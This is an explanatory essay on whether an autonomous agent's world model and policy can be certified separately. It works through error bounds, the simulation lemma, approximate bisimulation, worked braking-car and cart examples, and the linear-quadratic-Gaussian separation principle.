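# Can an AI agent's world model and its policy be certified separately?

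## The two claims and what a certificate would say

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. Driverless cars are agents, and so are language models that run commands on a company's servers. Engineers often divide an agent into two parts. Its world model is a description, written by hand or learned from data, that predicts what follows from each action. Its policy, which control engineers call the controller, is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. Certifying the agent means producing evidence, which others can check, that it will behave acceptably. Given this division, an obvious hope is to certify the predictions and the decisions separately, then join the two certificates with a short argument.

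### The agent and its environment

The usual picture of an agent comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets it out for AI researchers. The world is in some state. The agent takes an action, the state changes (partly by chance), and the agent receives an observation, which may be incomplete or wrong. Then the cycle repeats. The agent and its environment form a closed loop, because each affects the other. The paper's example is a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots a turn and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner.

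A robot like that never sees the state directly, so Kaelbling and colleagues split it into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator maintains a belief state, a probability distribution over the true state of the world given everything the robot has observed and done so far. Their example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with equal probability on each of those three and tries to move east. This works 90 percent of the time and otherwise sends it west, and if a wall is in the way, it stays where it is. If it does not then see the goal, the probabilities become 10 percent for the first square, 45 for the second and 45 for the fourth. After another eastward move without seeing the goal, they are 10, 16 and 74, so the robot has a fair idea of where it is even though every square it has seen looked the same.

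Each of those updates used the nine-in-ten figure, which is part of the world model. If the wheels work only half the time, the beliefs are wrong even though the arithmetic is right. So a claim about an agent's beliefs is in large part a claim about its world model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, defines policies and world models formally. A policy is a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation, so it covers the sensors as well as the physics. Because it can return a set of distributions rather than a single one, it can express "the reading is off by at most a metre" without assigning probabilities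 to the errors within that range.

### Two claims and a third ingredient

The claims that a split certificate would need are these:

- The model claim: the real environment differs from the world model by no more than a stated error.
- The policy claim: in every environment that differs from the world model by no more than that error, the agent running this policy meets the safety specification.

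If both claims are true, the real environment is one of those that the policy claim covers, so the agent is safe in reality. The hard part is finding a measure of how much two environments differ that makes both claims true and checkable at once. The policy claim also has to cover every environment close enough to the model, because a proof that the policy is safe in the model alone doesn't show that it is safe in a world that is merely similar. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of self-driving cars, divides the work in a similar way. It uses formal proof to cover every situation that a model of the physics allows, and testing to gather evidence that the model works as expected.

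*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives a guarantee over a whole set of environments. The method uses logs of a software agent's actions to estimate the probability of each outcome for each type of action. It then builds a set of probabilities around the estimates, wide enough to contain the true ones with a chosen confidence, and computes the worst risk of irreversible harm that any member of the set could produce. The result includes a confidence level and a ceiling on risk, which are easy to confuse. The confidence level applies to the model claim, because the logs might be unrepresentative by chance. The ceiling limits the risk that remains in each task even when the logs are representative.

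A certificate is checkable evidence, such as a proof or a statistical bound, that a stated claim holds under stated assumptions. Most published evidence about learned world models does not meet this standard. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), which compares learned world models with an older engineering tradition of simplified models, notes that researchers score the learned models on predictive accuracy, task reward and perceptual quality. Someone deploying a mission-critical system needs to know what happens when the model is wrong and whether anybody will know beforehand, which requires an error bound available in advance and a declared range within which it applies. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because an error anywhere between observation and feedback can lead to an unsafe decision.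 A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that safety engineers usually need to know how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse, which is a causal question.

An agent without a certificate may still be safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a certification method as a procedure that lists only safe agents, and proves that when agents can be arbitrary programs, every such method misses some safe ones. This limit still applies if the certificate is split in two.

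Both claims also depend on a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable and often includes a permitted probability of violation. In the definitions of Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification takes the policy and the world model together and returns a number between 0 and 1, so it can refer only to things the model represents. If the model represents only the positions and speeds of vehicles, for example, the specification can forbid collisions but not frightening a cyclist. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a model detailed enough to express the specification. They note that this is demanding for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because harm may depend on facts of almost any kind.

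This makes the two claims less independent. If the model is replaced with a coarser one, the policy claim may become impossible to state. Both claims can also hold while the specification permits something that people would never accept. Neither certificate covers this, so it has to be checked separately.

### Three senses of "separately"

People who want the two parts handled separately may want separate design, separate verification, or separate replacement. Separate design means one team builds the estimator and another builds the rule that acts on its output, with no loss compared with joint design. Separate verification means one person checks the model claim without knowing the policy, another checks the policy claim without access to the real world, and the two results combine. Separate replacement means a developer can change one part and keep the certificate for the other.

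None of these guarantees the others. A manufacturer can design the parts separately and then test only the finished product. Two certificates can combine today but not after an update, if the new world model has a larger error than the policy claim allows.

Separate design is attractive mostly because it lets specialists and suppliers divide the work. If the evidence can be divided too, it can also be reused. In *Modular Certification*, a study of aircraft software, Rushby (2001) describes how a supplier could build the safety argument for a component once and offer it for use in many aircraft, and how a manufacturer choosing among suppliers would have to redo only the argument for integrating the component into the aircraft.

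The main motive for separate verification is to reduce the amount of testing, and the clearest figures come from driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours and assume that society will require machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Even that would be weak evidence, because a car with exactly the unacceptable accident rate would have at least a 13 percent chance of finishing the test without an accident. The test would also have to start again if a programmer changed one line of the planning code. They propose instead to check sensing against about 100,000 hours of recorded data, with redundant sensors, and to prove that planning follows formal rules for safe distances.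 They concede in a footnote that the car's own actions affect what its sensors record, but expect that adding artificially varied data will deal with this.

Separate replacement matters to anyone who updates a system often. Writing for a consortium of British avionics firms, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) report in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* that for all but trivial changes, the cost of recertification depends on the size of the whole system. For many changes it approaches or exceeds the cost of the first certification. They want it to depend on the size of the change instead. Developers of AI agents face this problem more often, since they replace the underlying language model every few months. Baheri and Wei therefore attach their certificate to a filter on the agent's actions, so that it covers any model running behind the filter.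 Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Dual-Frontier* how one audit of the true environment can also be reused to check an unlimited series of later decisions, even if the developer keeps changing the learned world model.

If the world model and policy really can be certified separately, an independent auditor could check a company's simulator without seeing its planning code. Global rules for automated driving, which UN News (2026) reported in June, require audited safety management and set strict credibility criteria for virtual testing tools. The second requirement is roughly a model claim, since it concerns the simulator and not the driving. Demand for independent auditors extends to AI companies too. The Trump administration's AI task force, whose officials met with six of these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, has set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The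 Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

An auditor also cannot rely on records of the whole system to recover the split afterwards. Zhu and colleagues divide the loss from a bad decision into the part that the decision rule would have caused even with a perfect world model, and the remainder, which they attribute to the model. They construct a family of worlds in which the agent's recorded history and total loss are the same, but the share of the loss due to the rule ranges from all to none. Any method that divides the loss using only the record can therefore be wrong by at least half the total, however long the record is. The record lacks information about actions that the agent never tried, so someone has to test those actions.

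Despite these incentives, aviation regulators certify the aircraft as a whole. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes the same practice for on-board computers and their programs, which regulators approve only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. Rushby uses Concorde's tyres to explain why. An engineer could check a tyre in isolation against its normal interface with the aircraft, which consists of weight, grip and heat. But a disintegrating tyre could pierce a fuel tank in the wing, and that danger isn't part of the normal interface. Certification must therefore go beyond verifying that things work correctly and show that they cannot go badly wrong while other things are failing. Rushby considers it unworkable to certify control software apart from the thing it controls, and turns to a narrower scheme in which each program relies on explicit assumptions about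 the others.

### A car that has to stop

A simple example illustrates the two claims. A car drives at 10 m/s towards a fixed obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s², so its stopping distance is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. Every 0.1 s the car reads its distance to the obstacle, with an error of at most 1 m. Its policy is to brake fully at the first reading of 12 m or less. The specification is that the car never touches the obstacle.

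Suppose the car's first reading is above 12 m. When the car brakes, its previous reading was above 12 m, so the true distance at that reading was above 11 m. The car has travelled 1 m in the 0.1 s since then, so the true distance is now above 10 m and the car stops in time.

Here the model claim is that the readings are within 1 m of the truth and that the car moves and brakes as described. An engineer can check this with a tape measure and a test track, without knowing the 12 m threshold. The policy claim is the argument in the previous paragraph, which can be checked with only pencil and paper. If a supplier delivers a sensor with an error of half a metre, the argument still holds.

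With a sensor error of 3 m, the car may not stop in time. A previous reading above 12 m now guarantees only that the true distance was above 9 m, and so above 8 m when the brakes come on. In the worst case the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The policy has not changed and the new model claim may be true, but together they no longer guarantee that the car avoids the obstacle. Raising the threshold to 14 m restores the guarantee, but the car then sometimes stops almost 7 m short. In general, the threshold must be at least the sum of the stopping distance, the distance travelled between readings and the sensor error. With a 1 m error that sum is exactly 12 m, so the original design had no margin.

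The model claim also needs more conditions than a 1 m limit on sensor error. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, and it can crash even if every reading is accurate to within a metre. The 1 m limit also has to hold at the distances and speeds the car meets, which depend on when it brakes, and hence on the policy. In this example, a few lines of arithmetic connect the sensor's error to the risk of a collision. For an agent with a learned world model and a learned policy, what must hold for the two claims together to imply a claim about the real system?

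## How error in a world model becomes risk in the world

A footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues gives the simplest rule for joining the two claims. If a policy is proven to meet a safety specification over n steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.905. So a model that is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 can still leave almost a one in ten chance that the proof does not cover a particular 1,000-step run.

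Dalrymple and colleagues offer the rule in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. In their view, the guarantee includes a numerical measure of uncertainty about the model, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee.

### Running the model and the world side by side

When both the model and the world involve chance, the model's error is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, the model of the robot in the row of squares gives it a 90 percent chance of moving east and a 10 percent chance of moving west. If the real chances on a worn floor are 88 and 12 percent, the total variation distance is 0.02. The two distributions share 88 percentage points of "east" and 10 of "west", so the real and predicted outcomes can be drawn together in a way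 that makes them match 98 percent of the time, while each keeps its own probabilities.

Suppose we start the model and the world in the same state and draw every step this way. As long as the two runs agree, the policy receives the same observations in both and picks the same actions. Each step separates the runs with probability at most e, so they still agree after n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. A real run that agrees with the model run throughout is also a run of the model, so the proof covers it.

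Often the proof allows some failures. If the policy fails in the model with probability d, a real run can fail only if the model's run fails or the two runs diverge. The probability of a real failure is therefore at most d + 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is never more than d + ne. This bound makes a split certificate possible, because one person can work out d from the model and the policy alone, and another can work out e by comparing the model with the world.

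The product (1 − e)ⁿ requires the error limit e to hold at every step, whatever happened before. An auditor may know only the average error at each step over the situations the policy actually meets, called its visited distribution. In that case the sum ne is still valid, as Zhu and colleagues show, but the product may not be, because errors can concentrate in the runs that have gone right so far.

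Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the rule holds for every property that depends on a fixed number of steps, and that it is tight, meaning that some model and some world differ by exactly the bound. They also interpret the bound as a limit on how well an observer can tell a run of the model from a run of the world. If a fair coin decides which one the observer sees, then with e = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, even the best observer guesses correctly at most about 55 percent of the time.

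Bian and Abate's result requires an approximate probabilistic bisimulation between the model and the world. This is a pairing of states that look the same, where any move one state can make, the other can match by moving to a paired state, with a probability lower by at most e. The model doesn't need to have the same states as the world, which matters because a useful model may treat a million positions as a single cell. The exact definition is important because under a looser one from the literature, which Bian and Abate discuss, the error in the probability of reaching some state can jump to 1 within two steps, however small e is.

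A certificate of this kind must also be limited to a stated number of steps. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) includes a case in which one of two paired states can reach a goal and the other never can. If the goal is a crash, its probability might be zero in the model but one in 10,000 at each step in the world. The model and the world are nearly indistinguishable over a hundred steps, but a real agent that runs forever will eventually crash.

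Under this rule, even a small e gives a weak guarantee over a long run. The braking car reads its sensor every 0.1 s, or 36,000 times an hour. With e = 0.0001, the guaranteed probability that it stays safe for an hour is below 3 percent. To support the target set by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, one fatal accident per billion hours, e would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion. Confirming this by counting wrong predictions would require the billion-hour road test that splitting the certificate was meant to avoid. The split saves work only if the claim about the model can ignore harmless errors or rest on evidence other than error counts.

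### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, met the same problem from another direction. Kearns and Singh, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), designed an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, builds a model of the parts it has visited often, and plans in that model. They needed to know how accurate the model had to be. Their simulation lemma answers that if every transition probability and every payoff in the model is close enough to the truth, then any policy earns nearly the same total in the model as in the world. (Without discounting, they restrict this to policies whose average payoff settles down quickly enough.)

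The original version defined "close enough" strictly, with a permitted error that shrinks with the square of the number of states and the square of the number of steps. The number of visits the algorithm must make to each state grows with the fourth power of both quantities, and halving the tolerated error in the total requires sixteen times as many visits. Later versions measure the error in each transition by total variation distance, so the permitted error no longer depends on the number of states.

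The modern proof starts from an exact equation, which Zhu and colleagues state as their Theorem 2. Over H steps, a policy earns an average total reward of J in the world and Ĵ in the model. A run can also use the real world for its first t steps and the model for the rest. Its average total reward is Ĵ when t = 0 and J when t = H, so J − Ĵ is the sum of the changes in that average as t goes from 0 to H one step at a time.

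Moving a single step from the model to the world changes two things. One is the reward at that step. The other is where the run lands, and the model still scores everything after the landing. Write V̂ for the model's forecast of the total reward from a given state onwards. Then:

The difference between a policy's real expected return, J, and the return predicted by the world model, Ĵ, is the total of the model's errors over all steps. Each step contributes the average of the sum of two differences: the real reward minus the predicted reward, and the mean of V̂ over real next states minus its mean over predicted next states. V̂ is the return the model predicts from a given state onward under the policy, and the average is taken over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real world.

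The equation is exact. Its averages are over the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes in the real world, because everything before the switch happened there.

A bound follows if the next-state distributions differ by at most e in total variation distance. At most a share e of the probability has then moved, and at worst it has moved from the state with the highest forecast to the state with the lowest. The landing term is therefore at most e times the gap between those two forecasts, and the size of this gap depends on what the specification measures:

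- If the specification limits the probability of ever failing, V̂ is itself a probability. The gap is at most 1, each step adds at most e, and the total error over H steps is at most He.
- If the specification concerns a sum of rewards between 0 and 1, V̂ can be anything from 0 up to the number of steps left. The gaps are at most H − 1, H − 2 and so on down to 0, and the total error is at most eH(H − 1)/2, or roughly H²e/2.

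With H = 100 and e = 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 for the failure probability and about 5 out of a possible 100 for the summed reward. The reward bound grows with the square of H, but the maximum reward also grows with H, so the relative error is at most about 5 percent. That is half the figure for the failure probability, because a deviation late in a run affects few remaining rewards, while a crash counts in full whenever it happens. The absolute error matters when the specification limits a count. If a warehouse allows a robot an average of three minor violations per hundred steps, a model whose count could be off by five can't support a certificate, even if the robot commits none in simulation.

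Errors in predicted rewards do less damage than errors in predicted states, because a reward error adds at most its own size to the total error at each step and doesn't change which state the agent reaches next. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this comparison for agents that discount future rewards, and it holds here too.

The usual bound is also too pessimistic when the errors are large. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the proof of the usual bound adds another share e of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. With H = 100 and e = 0.05, the usual bound on the error is about 247, although the error cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the model's distribution and the true one, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps, and their bound in the same case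 is about 80. For e = 0.001, their bound is only slightly lower than the usual one, at 4.79 compared with 4.95.

A two-state example shows that no better bound is possible. In the world, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the model, it moves with probability e at each step to a state that has no reward and that it can't leave. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train the model, since better analysis of the same error figure can't tighten the bound.

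### When a near miss is good enough

Total variation distance has a serious weakness for physical systems. If a deterministic model predicts that a car will be at 10.00 m, and the car is always at 10.01 m, the predicted and actual outcomes never coincide. The total variation distance is therefore 1 and (1 − e)ⁿ is zero, even though the model is excellent for almost any purpose.

The remedy is to measure the distance between the real and predicted paths. Suppose they always stay within a distance r of each other, and in the model the policy always keeps more than r away from danger. Then the real system is safe, because if it ever entered a dangerous state, the model's state at that moment would be within r of danger, which the policy claim rules out. Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019) use this argument for drones and cars in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*.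 They enlarge every obstacle by r, shrink every target area by r, and then look for a policy that succeeds in the model under these stricter rules. The extra metre in the car's braking threshold allowed for sensor error in the same way.

The distance r builds up over time, and the policy has a large influence on how fast. Suppose that the real and predicted positions differ by a gap g. At the next step the model adds a new error of at most δ, and the closed loop multiplies the old gap by at most some factor L. The new gap is then at most Lg + δ. Starting with no gap, after n steps it is at most δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). With a one-step error of 0.01 this gives:

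| Growth factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With L = 0.9 the gap never exceeds 0.1, however long the system runs.

The same machine can have any of these growth factors, depending on its policy. For example, if nobody steers a drifting cart, its distance from the centre line might grow by 10 percent at each step, so L is 1.1. A policy that steers back by 20 percent of the distance at each step reduces L to 0.9. A policy that steers back by 230 percent sends the cart across the line each time, and L is 1.2.

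Feedback shrinks the gap. If the cart replays a fixed list of steering commands, L stays at 1.1, even if the good policy produced that list earlier, because the commands no longer respond to where the cart is. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds prediction error for a fixed sequence of actions, so its growth factor leaves out feedback, but the corresponding factor in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) depends on the policy as well as the model.

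Different people can check the two quantities that determine r, although the two claims seem tied together because nobody can compute r without knowing the policy. The first quantity, δ, is a bound on the difference between the cart's real next position and the one the model would predict from the cart's real current position. An engineer can measure δ without knowing how the policy chooses actions, provided that the tests cover the states and actions that will occur. The second quantity, L, limits how far that prediction can differ from the one the model makes from its own slightly different current position. The two predictions differ by at most L times the gap between the two current positions. Both come from running the model with the policy, so an analyst can find L without touching the cart.

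Computer scientists also call such a relation between a model and a system an approximate bisimulation, and state its precision as a distance. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) proves that the real system is safe if the distance between the states the model can reach and the unsafe states is greater than the precision.

When engineers can't derive the distance from the physics, they estimate it by conformance testing, in which they run the system and its model on the same inputs and measure how far the outputs drift apart. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar method. They draw random scenarios, run the same controller on both the system and the model, and keep the largest distance found. In one of their examples, 2,964 scenarios are enough to establish with 99.9999 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of scenarios drawn the same way stay within that distance.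 This is weaker than a proof that covers every scenario, because the remaining 1 percent could include the dangerous ones.

The same example shows that a general-purpose distance can require an unnecessary margin. The system has two coordinates, and the task is to finish within 0.5 of a target. The model is exact for the coordinate that the controller can move, but wrongly predicts that steering disturbs the other one. The largest distance between the real and predicted paths is 0.43, so the model's path would have to end within 0.07 of the target. Ghosh and colleagues propose counting only cases where the model's path succeeds and the real path fails, and measuring how narrowly the model's path succeeds. There are no such cases here, so the required margin is 0.

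The smaller margin applies only to the sampled tasks and controllers. The larger margin doesn't depend on the obstacles or targets, and it doesn't depend on the controller either if the search covers all possible inputs. For a company that wants to replace its policy without testing the model again, the larger margin may be the better choice, even though it is wasteful.

Real systems often have both kinds of error. A cart's position might be within a centimetre of the prediction on almost every step, but far from it on the rare step when a wheel slips. According to *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches and chance, some of the relations in use allow a trade-off between errors in probability and distances between outputs. The claim about the model can then be "within δ, except with probability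 e". The two arguments combine, with the small errors going into the safety margin and the rare large ones into the sum d + ne.

### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

Neither δ nor e measures whether an error affects the decision. Zhu and colleagues prove this in both directions in Corollary 2.

A tiny error in a world model can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 in both the world and the model. Action B succeeds with probability 0.4995 in the world and 0.5005 in the model. The model's largest error is 0.001, but an agent relying on it to maximize its chance of success would choose B, even though A is more likely to succeed. A similar example can be constructed for any error above zero.

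The loss here is only 0.0005, and small losses are typical when an agent picks whatever scores best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that such an agent falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the error that the simulation lemma allows. That error can be large over many steps, but over one or a few steps a small model error changes the ranking only of actions that are nearly equal in value. It would therefore invalidate a certificate that the agent always takes the best action, but not one that the agent gives up little value.

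This protection disappears if the agent uses its model in a less orderly way. Zhu and colleagues construct an agent with three actions whose true rewards are 0, 0 and some large amount. Its model is correct except that it assigns the first action a tiny positive reward. The agent takes the second action if the model predicts a positive reward for the first, and the third otherwise, so this tiny error makes it miss the entire large reward. The model still correctly predicts that the second action earns nothing, so anyone who evaluated the chosen action in the model would see how poor it was. It is therefore safer to certify the policy that planning produces than to certify the planning procedure and assume that small model errors have small effects.

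A large model error can also be harmless. For example, a delivery robot's next state records whether the parcel arrives and whether a corridor lamp is on. One action delivers the parcel with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, in both the model and the world. The lamp is always off in the world and always on in the model. No predicted state occurs, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the (1 − e)ⁿ rule gives no guarantee. But if only the parcel matters, every policy earns the same in the model as in the world. In the exact equation for J − Ĵ, the landing term is zero because V̂ doesn't depend on the lamp.

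The model's error about the lamp is harmless only under this specification and these dynamics. If the robot's camera fails in the dark, or if a later version of the specification forbids entering unlit corridors, the same model becomes dangerous.

The same model can be useful for one decision but not for another. An example adapted from Zhu and colleagues, with numbers chosen for convenience, has three actions. The first succeeds 25 percent of the time, the second somewhere between 20 and 30 percent, and the third 75 percent. This is enough information to certify a switch from the first action to the third, but not from the first to the second, which could raise or lower the success rate.

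### The accuracy that a certificate has to state

A model claim therefore needs more than the error bound and declared range described earlier. The bound must be in a unit that the policy side can subtract from a margin or add to a probability, and it must apply to a stated number of steps. The error should cover only the quantities that the specification depends on, directly or through their later effects.

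For the drifting cart, a usable model certificate could guarantee that from any position within 2 m of the centre line, and for any steering command the motor can execute, the next position is within 1 cm of the prediction, except with probability at most one in a million. The policy certificate could then guarantee that, in the model, the growth factor is at most 0.9 and, with probability at least 0.998, the cart stays more than 10 cm from every obstacle and more than 10 cm inside the 2 m range for 1,000 steps. The small errors add up to at most 1 cm/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cm, which is within the margin. The rare large errors add at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 to the risk. The real cart therefore hits an obstacle within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003.

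As with the braking car, a larger model error would break this guarantee. A more accurate model, with an error of half a centimetre, needs no new argument about the gap, but the analyst still has to recompute L and the 0.998 because they are properties of the policy running in a particular model. The policy certificate stays valid unchanged only if the supplier keeps the same model and tightens its error limit, or if the analyst proved the result for a set of models that includes the new one.

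## When estimation and control can be designed separately

For the drifting cart, the analyst had to recompute parts of the policy certificate even when the new model was more accurate. In one class of control problems, however, an engineer can replace the sensor and the estimator behind it, leave the rule for acting unchanged, and still have the best possible controller. Control theorists call this kind of result a separation principle, meaning that under stated conditions the best controller is the best estimator followed by a rule that acts on its estimate.

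### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem

Write xₖ for the state of the world at step k, uₖ for the agent's action and yₖ for its sensor reading. The world is linear:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

The agent knows the matrices A, B and C. The terms wₖ and vₖ are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Each step adds a quadratic penalty, xₖᵀQxₖ + uₖᵀRuₖ, which is a weighted sum of squares that penalizes both being away from the target (zero) and acting. The agent aims to minimize the average total penalty.

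If the agent could see the state, its best action would be −Kₖxₖ. An engineer finds the gain Kₖ by working backwards from the last step. Since the agent can't see the state, it estimates it with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the state from the previous estimate and action, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The result, x̂ₖ, is the average state given everything the agent has observed and done. According to the separation theorem, the best action is then −Kₖx̂ₖ, with the same gain.

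This separation is not obvious. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that estimation and control are different optimization problems, and that the estimate with the smallest error need not lead to the lowest control cost. Lee also notes that the control gain depends on A, B and the cost weights, while the filter's gain depends on A, C and the noise. Neither calculation uses the other's result. But both use A, and the running filter also uses B to predict what each action does, so the two teams still share a world model.

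### Why the actions drop out

A one-dimensional example shows the main steps of the proof. A cart stands on a track, x cm from its target. At each step, a push moves the cart u cm, and then a random knock with variance 1 moves it again. A sensor then measures the new position with noise of variance 2. The penalty for each step is x² + 6u².

Suppose the current estimate has an error variance of 1. The knock adds 1, so the prediction for the next step has an error variance of 2. The reading has the same error variance, so the filter averages the two. The average of two independent errors of variance 2 has variance 1, so the estimate's error variance stays at 1 from step to step.

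The push doesn't affect the estimation error. If the estimate is 6 cm and the push is −2, the prediction is 4, and a reading of 5 gives a new estimate of 4.5. If the push is −5 instead, the cart ends up 3 cm further back, the prediction is 1, and the same sensor noise gives a reading of 2 and a new estimate of 1.5. The cart and the estimate both shift by 3 cm, so the error is the same. If the current error is ε, the next one is ½(ε + w − v), which doesn't contain the push, u.

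The cost needs one piece of algebra. When the agent can see the state and acts optimally, each squared centimetre of displacement adds 3 to the long-run cost. For any push from any position,

x² + 6u² + 3(x + u)² = 3x² + 9(u + x/3)².

The left side is the cost of this step plus the long-run cost of the cart's position after the push. The knock then adds 3 × 1 = 3 on average. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the long-run terms cancel over many steps, and the average cost per step is 3 plus 9 times the average of (u + x/3)².

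An agent that sees x can make the square zero by pushing back a third of the distance. An agent that sees only x̂ can't, because x = x̂ + ε. But ε averages to zero whatever the agent has observed, so the average of (u + x/3)² equals the average of (u + x̂/3)² plus a ninth of the error variance. The average cost per step therefore has three parts:

- 3 for the random knocks
- 1 for imperfect sensing
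- 9 times the average of (u + x̂/3)², for the agent's choices

No policy can change the 3 or the 1. Pushing back by a third of the estimate makes the last part zero, so the total is 4. Pushing back by half the estimate raises the total to about 4.33. With a poorer sensor, whose noise has variance 6, the error variance settles at 2 and the lowest possible total is 5, but the best push is still a third of the estimate.

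The general proof is the same, with matrices in place of numbers. Kreidl (2025) notes in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* that the error covariance, the matrix version of the error variance, is calculated without using the readings or the actions. An auditor can therefore compute the estimator's accuracy before the system runs.

Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, write that early authors often took the independence of the error for granted. In continuous time it needs a careful proof, because one has to rule out that a nonlinear rule could extract extra information from the data. In discrete time, the delay between reading and acting removes the problem. The agent knows its own past actions, so it can subtract their effects and recover the readings it would have had without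 acting. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that separation still holds when the noise is not Gaussian, although the best estimate is then no longer a linear function of the readings.

Lee treats stability, meaning that disturbances die out, separately from optimality. Ignoring noise, each step multiplies the cart's displacement by two thirds and adds a contribution from the estimation error, which itself halves at each step. The displacement doesn't affect the estimation error, so the whole system is stable if both factors are below 1 in size. One engineer can check the displacement factor and another the error factor. These separate checks work for any pair of gains, including poor ones, which probably makes the stability result more useful for certification than the optimality result.

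### Belief states, estimates and certainty equivalence

Writers use "separation" for several properties that differ in strength. The weakest is that an agent can act optimally using only its belief state. Kreidl explains that this holds for any single agent that knows the model and remembers what it has observed and done. It doesn't cover Witsenhausen's problem, in which two controllers can't share what they know. If the sensor noise depends only on the most recent state and action, a filter can also update the belief state at each step without storing the whole history. Problems with this structure and a finite number of states are called partially observed Markov decision processes, and the robot in the row of squares faced one.

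Kreidl's example is a machine that is either good or bad. A good machine goes bad with probability 20 percent in each period and stays bad until someone repairs it. Running a bad machine for one period costs 10, and a repair costs 5. A sensor reports the machine's condition correctly 70 percent of the time, and a diagnostic test raises this to 90 percent for the next reading. The belief state is the probability that the machine is bad. Suppose it is 30 percent, two periods remain, and the test costs 0.5 (half of Kreidl's figure). The average cost over the two periods is 7 for repairing now, 6.7 for running without the test, and 6.2 for running with it.

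The test is the best choice, but an agent that knew the machine's condition would never run it. The rule for a known state therefore doesn't help the agent choose here, even though the belief state is sufficient. An auditor can still check the filter alone, because updating the belief uses the model and not the costs or the policy. Checking the decision rule also requires the model, because the figure of 6.2 depends on the probabilities of the next reading, and so on the sensor's error rates.

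A stronger property is that the best action depends on the data only through the single estimate x̂. Derpich and Yüksel reserve the word "separation" for this. It can hold for linear systems with Gaussian noise even when the cost isn't quadratic, because the error covariance is fixed in advance and x̂ then determines the whole belief state. The rule may still differ from the one for a known state. For example, the braking car acts on its latest reading but brakes at 12 m, when it could brake at 11 m with a perfect sensor. Checking such a rule requires knowing how accurate the estimator is, but not how it works.

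Certainty equivalence is stronger still. It means that treating the estimate as the truth gives the best action. The cart has this property, since it pushes back a third of the distance whether the distance is known or only estimated. Someone can then check the rule using only A, B and the cost weights, and the check remains valid after any change of sensor that leaves the theorem's conditions in place. But certainty equivalence doesn't guarantee that every component can be designed alone. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) studies systems in which an encoder determines what is sent to the controller, and notes that certainty-equivalent rules can be optimal even where separated designs may not be.

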